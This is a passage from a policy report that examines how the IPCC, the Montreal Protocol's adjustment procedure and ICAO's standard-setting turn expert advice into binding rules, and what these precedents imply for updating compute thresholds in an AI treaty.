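| Third assessment, 2001 | 23 | Never | – |
| Fourth assessment, 2007 | 25 | Durban, 2011 | Kyoto targets for 2013–2020, and developed countries' emission reports from 2015 |
| Fifth assessment, 2013 | 28 | Katowice, 2018 | Reports under the Paris Agreement, due from the end of 2024 |

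The IPCC's fourth assessment counted one tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and its fifth raised that value by 12 per cent, to 28. A country that emits 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane would exactly meet a cap of 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the old value. Switching to the new value would raise its total to 103 million tonnes and put it in breach, although its emissions had not changed. The change has less effect on a target set as a percentage of an earlier year's emissions, because the country recalculates that year too. However, a country that has cut its carbon dioxide but not its methane will still appear to have made less progress than it did under the old value.

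The parties adopt the global warming potentials (GWPs) in a named IPCC report rather than letting them update automatically. The main reason is that a new conversion factor would change the quantity that governments bargained over when they accepted a cap. Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol required the parties to review the GWPs regularly, but applied any revision only to commitments adopted afterwards.

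Governments also have practical reasons to choose the values themselves. Emission reports go back to 1990, and totals are comparable only if every country uses the same factors for every year. There is also not always a single "latest IPCC value" for a treaty to follow. The fifth assessment has a second figure for methane from fossil sources and another set of values that includes carbon-cycle feedbacks, so in 2022 the parties to the climate convention had to specify which table they meant and exclude its figure for fossil methane. The rules agreed at Katowice name the fifth assessment and allow values from a later one only once the parties agree to them, so the sixth assessment's revised figures did not automatically replace the earlier ones when they came out in 2021.

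An IPCC task force writes the guidelines for national inventories, the yearly accounts of a country's emissions, but the parties to the Paris Agreement decide which edition countries must use. The guidelines give methods for estimating emissions that nobody can measure directly. The simplest method multiplies an activity by a default emission factor. If a country has a million dairy cows and the default is 100 kilograms of methane per cow each year (a round number for illustration), it reports 100,000 tonnes of methane, or 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at a global warming potential of 28. A country with better data can use its own factor. The Paris rules require the 2006 edition and any later version that the parties agree on. The IPCC published a refinement in 2019, but its use is voluntary.

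Inside the IPCC, governments scrutinize global warming potentials (GWPs) and inventory guidelines less than the prose of a summary. They only accept the chapter that contains the GWPs, and they do the same with most of the guidelines, though they adopt an overview chapter section by section. Governments can probably tolerate this because neither has legal force until the parties make their own decision. If updates were automatic, accepting a chapter would in effect change the law, and delegates would have good reason to fight over its tables.

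The second decision takes time. Governments adopted the fifth assessment's value for methane at Katowice more than five years after it was published, and the first reports that had to use it were due six years after that. Governments could tolerate this delay because the value had changed by 12 per cent, but a compute threshold would be far out of date after such a wait.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

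Governments can also affect a report by controlling its schedule and funding. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, but governments have not agreed when the three working groups should finish. Robert Vautard, the French co-chair of Working Group I, says in Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that such timetables normally pass in "a matter of minutes".

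The disagreement is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end at the UN climate summit in November 2028. The co-chairs proposed approving all three reports by September 2028. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted the reports finished in 2028, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted.

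Supporters of an early date say an assessment is of little use if it arrives after the decisions it should inform. Without new reports, negotiators in 2028 would have to rely on ones from 2021 and 2022. Opponents argue that scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish their research and to fit unpaid IPCC work around their jobs. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that tying the reports to UN negotiations threatens the panel's independence. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor from Sweden, thinks some countries are simply stalling. The worry about participation is reasonable, but poor countries don't all want a later date, and the least developed ones want the faster schedule.

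In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the schedule for the reports to four options, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Two options would complete the reports by September or October 2028, and the other two would complete the last one in February or July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028 (Bomzan, 2026). Even on the fastest schedule, only Working Group I's report would be ready by then, so the other two reports could inform only the political phase.

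The October meeting ended without a budget and, for the sixth meeting in a row, without a timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes a "serious funding crisis". Governments resumed the session online and agreed on a budget for 2027 on 4 December, just before the money was due to run out. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in April that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. Waiting until March misses that deadline, so the countries that wanted a later date may already have got one.

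Under the default rule, spending authority lapses if governments do not agree on a budget, and there is no timetable if they do not agree on one. A government that prefers delay therefore only needs to withhold its consent, without persuading anyone else.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). But the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. As it pointed out the next day, any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by no longer taking part and can return by taking part again.

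The United States had already been absent for almost a year. Early in 2025 the administration stopped its delegation from attending a session in Hangzhou, the first the country had missed since 1988. It also nominated no authors, paid nothing that year and ended the contract for Working Group III's support staff. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal puts past American payments at about $67 million, which is around 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor gave.

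American scientists are still taking part in the IPCC's work. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the seventh assessment, nominated through other channels, and a group of universities is raising money for their travel. While the US government stays away, it gives up its say over the wording of the summaries. Leaving the climate convention, which Trump ordered in the same memorandum, has a more direct legal effect because it would end the duty to report national emissions. That withdrawal takes effect a year after written notice.

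### Slowness, caution and what approval buys

Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton professor who has contributed to several IPCC reports, estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of the science in each assessment is new. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, he would like the IPCC to write the big reports less often and put more effort into short ones on questions that policymakers raise. That would help the IPCC advise governments faster, but governments would still have to agree on the subject, schedule and budget of each short report.

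Critics also say that consensus makes the reports too cautious. The Berlin case supports this criticism of the summaries, because delegates who cannot agree delete text. But scientists are responsible for some of the caution. The fourth assessment projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Ending government approval would not have changed that range, because the scientists themselves left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow after finding too little published research to quantify them.

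Defenders of approval reply that a delegation that has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily dispute the science at the next climate talks, so negotiators can start from a shared set of facts. Gehring describes the same effect for chemicals. The commitment is political and has no legal force, so it may not outlast the government that made it. The United States attended every session until 2025, including the one that approved the latest synthesis report in 2023, but stopped taking part under a new administration.

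Line-by-line approval seems worth a hard week and some lost paragraphs, at least for findings that governments will later have to negotiate over. Giving every government the power to hold up the budget and the publication date is harder to defend. It has led to nearly three years of argument over the seventh assessment and does nothing to commit anyone to the findings. A treaty could separate the two powers by fixing reporting dates and several years of funding at the start, while still having governments approve each summary.

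## How the Montreal Protocol turns expert advice into binding limits

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, lets governments act on expert findings more quickly than the climate treaties do. When the IPCC revises a figure, nothing changes in law until the parties to the climate treaties agree by consensus to use it. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties that fail to reach consensus can vote to tighten an existing limit. This change, called an adjustment, binds every party without ratification.

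The Protocol has also become a climate treaty. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Industry replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 the use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045, and a smaller group by 85 per cent by 2047. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, estimates that these cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in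 2024.

### What the panels do

Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to assess the treaty's limits at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, which then have a year to report. The parties decide the panels' membership and terms of reference. One panel covers atmospheric science and another covers the effects of ozone loss. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), covers the matters that governments bargain over most. It advises whether a substitute exists for a given use, what it costs and how soon factories could switch.

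Committees for sectors such as refrigeration, foams and medical products do much of TEAP's detailed work, and many of their members come from the industries concerned. TEAP also reviews requests for exemptions and estimates how much money developing countries will need to comply. It works continuously, producing more than its four-yearly assessments. In July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), TEAP briefed governments on funding, and the governments also discussed fire-fighting gas in airliners and propellants for inhalers. The panels' next full assessments are due by 31 December 2026, and the parties will consider them in 2027.

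TEAP assesses and recommends, but it can't change a limit. Its advice carries more weight than the IPCC's because the political body that receives it can turn it into law at one meeting.

### What the parties can adjust

Article 2(9) allows adjustments to the limits on production and consumption of substances that the treaty already lists, including their scope, size and timing. It also allows adjustments to the conversion factors that let governments add different gases together. For most substances the factor is the ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which compares the damage from one tonne of a gas with the damage from one tonne of CFC-11. A country's consumption of a group of substances is:

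consumption = Σ ODP<sub>*i*</sub> × (production<sub>*i*</sub> + imports<sub>*i*</sub> − exports<sub>*i*</sub>)

An adjustment goes through these steps:

1. The panels report under Article 6.
2. The secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
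5. The depositary, the UN office that keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties. The adjustment binds them six months later unless the decision sets a different date.

The Protocol is therefore one of the few treaties under which a dissenting state has neither a veto nor an opt-out. In practice, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists fourteen, from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a government that expects to lose one has a reason to bargain for better terms beforehand.

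A change in a conversion factor doesn't always change what a country may do. In 1995 the parties lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex, and its limits are percentages of each country's 1991 consumption, so the factor cancels out. The same meeting did tighten the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage than CFCs and replaced them in many uses. Each developed country's cap had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its CFC consumption that year, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows the 3.1 cut to 2.8. For a country that had used 200 ODP-weighted tonnes of HCFCs and 10,000 of CFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 510 tonnes to 480.

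The Kigali Amendment extended the procedure to the global warming potentials of HFCs. The ozone treaty's parties haven't yet tried to update those values, but in principle they could now do so over one government's objection, which the climate treaties' parties can't do.

### Why the voting rule changed in 1990

The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), also required a two-thirds vote, but the states in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. Industrial countries used most of the CFCs, so a few large consumers could together block a change even if every developing country voted for it.

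That formula was hard to defend once the parties wanted China and India to join. Both were likely to use far more CFCs as they grew richer, and they would not join without help to pay for substitutes. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties created a fund for this and, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out, replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities. Kemp's *Framework for the Future* (2014), a study of voting in the climate talks, explains that the new rule also reassured developed countries, which feared that developing countries would unite and outvote them. Developing countries make up roughly three-quarters of today's 198 parties, enough to reach two-thirds by themselves, but they still need the votes of more than half of the developed countries.

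An AI treaty could copy this by requiring one majority among states with large AI data centres and another among the remaining states. This only works if the first group is big enough. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would regain its veto. The treaty would also need an agreed way to sort countries. Kemp considers a double majority for the climate convention but reports an interviewee's warning that the convention's lists of developed and developing countries are too contested to use for this purpose.

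Drafters of an AI agreement could also borrow the 1987 text's default schedule. It required CFCs to be cut to 50 per cent of 1986 levels from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments therefore needed a large majority to stop the cut. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, a government can keep a compute threshold from falling simply by withholding its agreement.

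### Two adjustments from report to law

In 1988 an expert panel linked CFCs to ozone losses well above what models had predicted. Gallagher (Houston Journal of International Law, 1991) traces the governments' response. In May 1989 more than 80 of them agreed in principle to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000. A working group then used the assessment panels' first reports to prepare new limits, and the secretariat circulated drafts in December. The parties adopted the adjustment in London on 29 June 1990. It moved the old schedule's final limit, 50 per cent of 1986 levels, from 1998 to 1995, then lowered the limit to 15 per cent in 1997 and zero from 2000.

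The London adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), just over eight months after adoption. In November 1992 the parties again brought forward the end of CFC use in developed countries, to 1996. Within about five years of signing the treaty, governments had replaced a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out without having to ratify either change.

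The largest later adjustment covered HCFCs. In late 2006 the parties asked TEAP to examine further measures against ozone depletion, with a focus on HCFCs. Several governments proposed faster cuts in March 2007, and the parties adopted a combined version of these proposals in Montreal that September. The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008.

| | Before the 2007 adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
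| **Developed countries** | | |
| Limit from 2010 | 35% of baseline | 25% of baseline |
| Limit from 2015 | 10% | 10% |
| Limit from 2020 | 0.5%, for servicing old equipment | Zero, with up to 0.5% for servicing until 2030 |
| **Developing countries** | | |
| Baseline | Consumption in 2015 | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cuts on the way | None | 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 |
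| End of use | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |

The new baseline may have mattered as much as the percentages. Under the old rule, a developing country that used more HCFCs in 2015 would have received a higher limit for the next 25 years. The parties removed that incentive by choosing baseline years only two or three years away. Developing countries accepted the faster schedule along with a promise that the fund would provide stable and sufficient money to cover their agreed costs.

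Adjustments can also loosen a limit. The most recent one, adopted in 2018, widened the small allowance for HCFCs after the phase-out. The allowance had covered only the servicing of refrigerators and air conditioners, and the adjustment added fire protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and aerosols for treating burns.

### New substances need consent

Adjustments apply only to listed substances. To add a substance, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Under a clause in the 1987 text, a decision to add a substance would take effect after a two-thirds vote, though the same paragraph also referred the parties to the ordinary amendment procedure. The London meeting deleted the clause.

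Gallagher reports that negotiators at the same meeting had learned of "designer substances", chemical variations on the listed CFCs that the treaty did not legally cover. Adjustments could not cover them, so the parties adopted an amendment covering other CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. They hoped it would enter into force on 1 January 1992, but too few states had ratified it by then, and it took effect that August, 17 months after the adjustments from the same meeting. In 1990 the parties addressed HCFCs only in a non-binding resolution, because they were still too useful as replacements for CFCs. Another amendment set binding limits on HCFCs in 1992, and only after that could the parties use adjustments to tighten them.

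HFCs followed the same path under the Kigali Amendment, which needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019. Ten years after its adoption, 23 of the 198 parties had still not ratified it. Trade restrictions encourage them to do so. Since 1990, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular substance has counted as a non-party for that substance, and parties may not trade in the substance with non-parties. A government can still refuse the controls, but it may lose suppliers and customers if it does.

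In an AI treaty, lowering a compute threshold would resemble an adjustment under the Protocol. Extending the treaty from training models to running them would resemble adding a substance, and would need each government's consent if drafters copied the Protocol. Developers might look for the equivalent of designer substances, such as a training method that the treaty's definition of computation misses. MIRI's whitelist avoids this problem by listing what is allowed, the reverse of the Protocol's approach.

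### Methyl bromide and the fight over exemptions

Methyl bromide gave governments more reason to contest the experts' advice. Farmers inject it into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The Protocol required developed countries to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approve. Under 1997 criteria, a use is critical if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. Each government nominates an amount, TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviews the request and recommends a figure, and the parties decide.

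Field trials can show whether another pesticide kills the pests, but they can't settle how much income a grower should have to lose before an alternative counts as infeasible. For 2005 the United States requested about 9,900 tonnes of methyl bromide, or 39 per cent of its 1991 consumption. The treaty had allowed it only 30 per cent in 2003 and 2004, so it was asking for more after the ban than it had been allowed just before it. The parties could not agree in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. There they reached a political compromise, granting the United States 8,942 tonnes (35 per cent) but allowing only 7,659 tonnes (30 per cent) to come from new production or imports. American users had to draw the remaining 1,283 tonnes from stocks.

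The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, then sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that its rules broke the parties' decisions on critical-use exemptions. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that these decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The court reasoned that if they were, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the Senate. The blog post *international non delegation doctrine* (2006) interprets the ruling to mean that Congress can never delegate lawmaking power to such a body. That reading seems too broad, because the passage the post quotes is conditional and concerns the exemption decisions. Article 2(9) states that adjustments "shall be binding on all Parties", but the clause on critical uses has no such wording.

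The case is still a reason for drafters of an AI treaty to state plainly that any later decisions on exemptions or thresholds are binding. Even then, an American company might challenge those decisions in court. The exemptions for safe uses in MIRI's November draft would probably lead to the same kind of dispute, since governments would be arguing for particular companies as well as for a general rule.

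Growers eventually found alternatives, and the requests shrank. In November 2026 the parties decided that the methyl bromide committee would normally need to report only every two years.

### What the parties did with expert findings in 2025 and 2026

The parties have adopted no adjustment since 2018, but they still rely on the panels for decisions about money, definitions and compliance. In Kigali in November 2026, they approved steam plasma arc, a method of destroying unwanted gases at very high temperatures. Under the treaty, countries subtract from their production any amount they destroy with an approved technology, so the parties changed how countries calculate their totals without adopting an adjustment or an amendment.

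Money was harder to agree on. The trade publication Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reports that TEAP estimated in July that the fund would need $1.28 to $1.75 billion for 2027–2029. The parties settled on $695 million, or 40 to 54 per cent of that estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls the sum adequate and notes that $335 million of it is carried over from earlier years, which leaves only $360 million in new contributions. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The leftover money suggests that countries were slow to spend what they had, so the shortfall may do less harm than its size implies. But donors plainly treated TEAP's figure as a starting point for negotiation.

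The panels have also found a problem that reporting alone would have missed. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22. Reported emissions dropped sharply around 2014, but atmospheric measurements did not show the same fall. In 2024, NRDC cited studies that attribute 20 to 50 per cent of the gap to eastern and northern China. HCFC-22 is also a raw material for other chemicals, and the treaty exempts such feedstocks from its limits on the assumption that manufacturers consume them entirely.

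In November 2025 the parties adopted a decision on HFC-23 that drew on an update from TEAP, but IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that they postponed a decision on feedstocks. A year later the parties encouraged countries to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. An adjustment would not help, because the dispute is over whether countries' reports are accurate, and governments have been much less willing to let the experts' findings settle that question.

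### Why the Protocol worked and what AI would share

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The usual explanation is that substitutes existed, few companies made the chemicals, governments could measure them and a fund paid poorer countries' costs. AI would meet some of these conditions, but none fully.

Substitutes are probably the biggest difference. Households could replace a CFC refrigerator with a CFC-free one, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the substitute chemicals. Developers under a compute limit can turn to better algorithms and data, but these would restore the dangerous abilities that the treaty is meant to prevent. Smaller, specialised models may be a substitute in fields such as medicine, where a user needs one task done well, but they offer little to a company or government that wants the most capable general system.

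The two cases are more alike in their number of producers. A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and few companies can now train the largest models. An AI treaty could also monitor the even fewer firms that make advanced chips. However, a threshold that falls as algorithms improve would bring more and more developers under the treaty, whereas ozone regulators dealt mainly with a few large factories from the start.

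Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Particles to Policy* that shared technical measurements have helped states cooperate, and cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Three of the four work for Stardust Labs, which develops reflective particles for cooling the planet, so they have an interest in showing that measurement can make such a technology governable. Their point fits the ozone record fairly well. Tonnes of CFCs are easy to define, and customs officers can count many of them. Training computation is also a definite quantity.

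The ozone treaty has an independent check that an AI treaty would lack. CFCs and HFC-23 spread through the air, where scientists in other countries can measure them and compare the results with what governments report. Even with these measurements, the gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions has lasted for more than a decade. A training run releases nothing that a foreign laboratory could sample, so without inspectors at the data centre, other governments would have to rely on indirect signs such as chip purchases and electricity use.

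The Protocol's fund would be hard to copy in an AI agreement because the costs would fall on different countries. It covers the extra cost of switching factories and equipment in developing countries, which TEAP can estimate. Under an AI limit, American and Chinese companies would lose the most, in forgone profits that no panel could reliably estimate. A fund could still persuade other states to join, for instance by paying for access to permitted AI services. The Protocol's trade restrictions would be easier to adapt, and MIRI's draft already includes a similar measure that would keep large numbers of AI chips away from states that do not join.

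Governments also had more time under the Protocol. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whenever someone releases it, so a fixed limit stays equally strict. Governments could schedule cuts ten or twenty years ahead and correct them when the panels reported. A fixed compute threshold, however, weakens every year. An AI treaty that borrowed the adjustment procedure would therefore also need to write future cuts into its text, as the Protocol does, so that the limit keeps falling while governments argue about whether it should fall faster.

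## How civil aviation standards bind unless a state objects

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, lets a council of 40 states adopt technical standards for all 193 members, but any member can opt out by declaring that its own rules will differ. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a government that loses a vote on an adjustment has to accept the result or leave the treaty.

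The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency in Montreal. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters from runway markings to pilots' licences, in 19 annexes and six sets of procedures. A new standard or practice typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption.

### Who writes a standard and who adopts it

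A standard is a specification that ICAO's members regard as necessary for the safety or regularity of international flights, and a recommended practice is one they regard as desirable. According to ICAO's 2013 paper *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, states "will conform" to a standard and must notify ICAO if they can't. They "will endeavour to conform" to a recommended practice, and ICAO urges but cannot require them to report departures.

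Article 37 of the convention requires ICAO to adopt and amend standards as necessary on eleven listed subjects, and on anything else concerning the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation. Article 54(l) assigns this task to the Council, ICAO's political body, which designates the standards as annexes "for convenience". Because the annexes are not part of the treaty text, no parliament has to ratify them.

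The experts work in two layers. Specialist panels draft, and the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, reviews what they write. Poland's Civil Aviation Authority and Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describe much the same path:

1. A government, the Council or an expert panel proposes a change.
2. The Commission examines the technical issues and, where necessary, sets up a group to work on them.
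3. The experts submit a draft, and the Commission gives it a preliminary review.
4. Governments, international organisations and industry comment.
5. The Commission revises the draft and recommends it to the Council, with an assessment of its effects and a plan for putting it into practice.
6. The Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote.

The Commission meets for three sessions a year, each about nine weeks long with a three-week break in the middle. Governments nominate its members and the Council appoints them, but they serve as independent experts. They have handled 17 of the 19 annexes, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. The Commission drafts rules but cannot adopt them. Governments do that, which puts the Commission one step above the ozone treaty's panels on the scale of authority.

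The main text of the convention is far harder to change than an annex. In October 2016 ICAO's members agreed to amendments enlarging the Council from 36 seats to 40 and the Commission from 19 to 21, each of which needed 128 ratifications. ICAO announced that Ecuador supplied the last ratification for both on 12 June 2026, bringing them into force after nine years and eight months. On 1 October the Commission still had 19 serving members. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports that members elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new Council seats on 20 November.

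Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the 40-member Council, or 27 votes, so 14 members can block one. No single state, including the United States, has a veto.

### Two ways to object

After the Council votes, governments can object collectively or individually. Under Article 90, an annex or an amendment to one takes effect within three months of the Council's sending it to all members, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of them register their disapproval. With 193 members, 97 would have to object before the deadline, which has never happened. The rule mainly discourages the Council from adopting standards that most members would oppose.

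A state can opt out of a standard individually under Article 38. If it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, it must notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, the state has 60 days from adoption to notify ICAO of the difference or say what it intends to do. The state doesn't need permission to differ, and ICAO must tell every other member about the difference.

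A state that declares a difference can set a weaker rule at home, but other states may then keep out the aircraft and crews that follow it. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness only if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that failed an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a list of its failings, and it may not fly internationally without the consent of each country it enters. The same restrictions apply to pilots whose licences fall short of international standards.

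The opt-out applies everywhere except over the high seas, where Article 12 requires aircraft to follow the rules of the air established under the convention. Two aircraft crossing the Atlantic need to follow the same rules about who gives way, and no country owns the airspace where they meet.

A compute threshold looks more like the high-seas rule than a licensing standard. Countries can remain fairly safe from another country's lax pilot rules by refusing its pilots. They would get little protection from refusing to recognise a dangerous model that a country trained after declaring a difference from a limit on AI training. An AI treaty could still use ICAO's opt-out for reporting formats or methods of counting FLOP, where a known difference does limited harm.

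### How long a tracking rule took after MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. No rule required anyone to track an airliner's position continuously over the ocean, and searchers had to reconstruct the flight's path from a few satellite signals. Almost every government and airline agreed that something had to change, but ICAO's tracking standard did not become applicable until 8 November 2018, 56 months after the disappearance.

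| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | ICAO convenes a special meeting on flight tracking. An industry task force starts work, and the satellite company Inmarsat offers airlines a free basic tracking service |
| December 2014 | The task force recommends that airlines track aircraft at least every 15 minutes |
| February 2015 | A conference of ICAO members backs a 15-minute standard |
| March 2015 | Australia announces a trial of 15-minute tracking with Malaysia and Indonesia |
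| November 2015 | The Council adopts the standard. In the same month, a UN radio conference reserves a frequency for tracking aircraft by satellite |
| November 2018 | The standard becomes applicable |

ICAO wrote and adopted the rule in 20 months, slightly less than its usual two years. The other 36 months gave airlines time to buy equipment and set up procedures, and national regulators time to change their own rules. Faster drafting would have saved little. The voluntary steps came much sooner. Airlines could use Inmarsat's offer within months of the accident, and many long-haul aircraft already had equipment that could report positions if the airline paid for the service.

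ICAO's tracking rule includes both a standard and a recommended practice. The standard requires tracking of large airliners (over 45.5 tonnes, with more than 19 seats) over the ocean where air traffic controllers don't already receive a position every 15 minutes. For a wider class of aircraft and routes, ICAO only recommends tracking.

An airliner cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres in 15 minutes, so one lost report still leaves a circle of about 159,000 square kilometres to search. In March 2016 the Council adopted a second standard to reduce that area. It requires new large aircraft in distress to transmit their position automatically at least once a minute, which cuts the circle to about 700 square kilometres. ICAO first set January 2021 as the starting date but later postponed it, and the requirement now covers aircraft built from 2024. Such postponements are awkward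 because only another amendment can change a published date, as the United States pointed out in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly.

Some of this slowness is deliberate. The 2013 paper proposed a resolution that would give governments enough time to implement each change and allow no annex to change more than once a calendar year. The resolution would also let the Council skip consultation on matters it thought urgent. The convention exempts aircraft types from a new airworthiness standard if the maker submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption.

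ICAO can act quickly when a rule forbids something instead of requiring new equipment. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, after tests had shown that a battery fire could overwhelm an aircraft's fire protection. The ban took effect less than six weeks later, on 1 April, because airlines only had to stop accepting the shipments. Lowering a compute threshold is closer to the battery ban than to the tracking standard, since a developer can comply by not starting a training run, which doesn't require three years of preparation. The long wait after MH370 is therefore a poor guide to how much lead time an AI limit would need, though the 20 months of drafting and review may be a fair one.

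### What happens when the stakes are economic

Tracking cost airlines relatively little and no government wanted to lose aircraft, but carbon dioxide divided the members much more. ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, made up of government experts with observers from industry and environmental groups, took about six years to agree on the text of a fuel-efficiency standard for new aircraft, which it did in February 2016. The Council adopted it in March 2017. The standard applied to most new aircraft designs from 2020, and from 2028 manufacturers may no longer build older designs that fail it.

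The standard rates an aircraft by a formula:

CO₂ metric = average(1/SAR) ÷ RGF<sup>0.24</sup>

SAR is the distance the aircraft flies in cruise per kilogram of fuel, and the formula averages the inverse of SAR over three aircraft weights. RGF is a measure of cabin floor area. A lower result is better, and the permitted maximum rises with the aircraft's take-off weight. Engineers can measure all of this, and they largely settled the formula several years before the standard was finished. Choosing the limit was harder. The committee considered ten levels of strictness, each of which would have forced manufacturers to improve or abandon a different set of models.

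Most manufacturers were going to meet the resulting limit anyway. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, calculated in 2016 that the standard would require new aircraft in 2028 to burn about 4 per cent less fuel in cruise than those delivered in 2015, and that market forces alone would probably cut fuel burn by more than 10 per cent. When the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote the standard into American law in January 2021, it expected no reduction in emissions. Governments had little need to declare a difference, because the committee had already removed most of what they might have objected to during negotiations.

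ICAO's offsetting scheme limits an obligation in a different way. Under CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to compensate for growth in their sector's emissions. Members agreed on the scheme in 2016, and the Council adopted the detailed rules as part of an annex in June 2018. Airlines had to start monitoring their emissions six months later. But governments made offsetting voluntary until 2027, so until then the offsetting rules bind a country's routes only if it opts in, which China, India, Russia and Brazil did not do.

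An airline's obligation in a given year is, in the scheme's present phase:

offsets = airline's emissions × (*S* − *B*) ÷ *S*

*S* is the whole sector's emissions that year and *B* is a baseline, which governments originally set at the average for 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020 and would have pulled the baseline down. Suppose that the sector emitted 100 units in 2019, 40 in 2020 and 105 in some later year (the last two are round figures for illustration). An airline responsible for a million tonnes would owe the following:

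| Baseline | *B* | Offsets owed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020, as first agreed | 70 | 333,000 tonnes |
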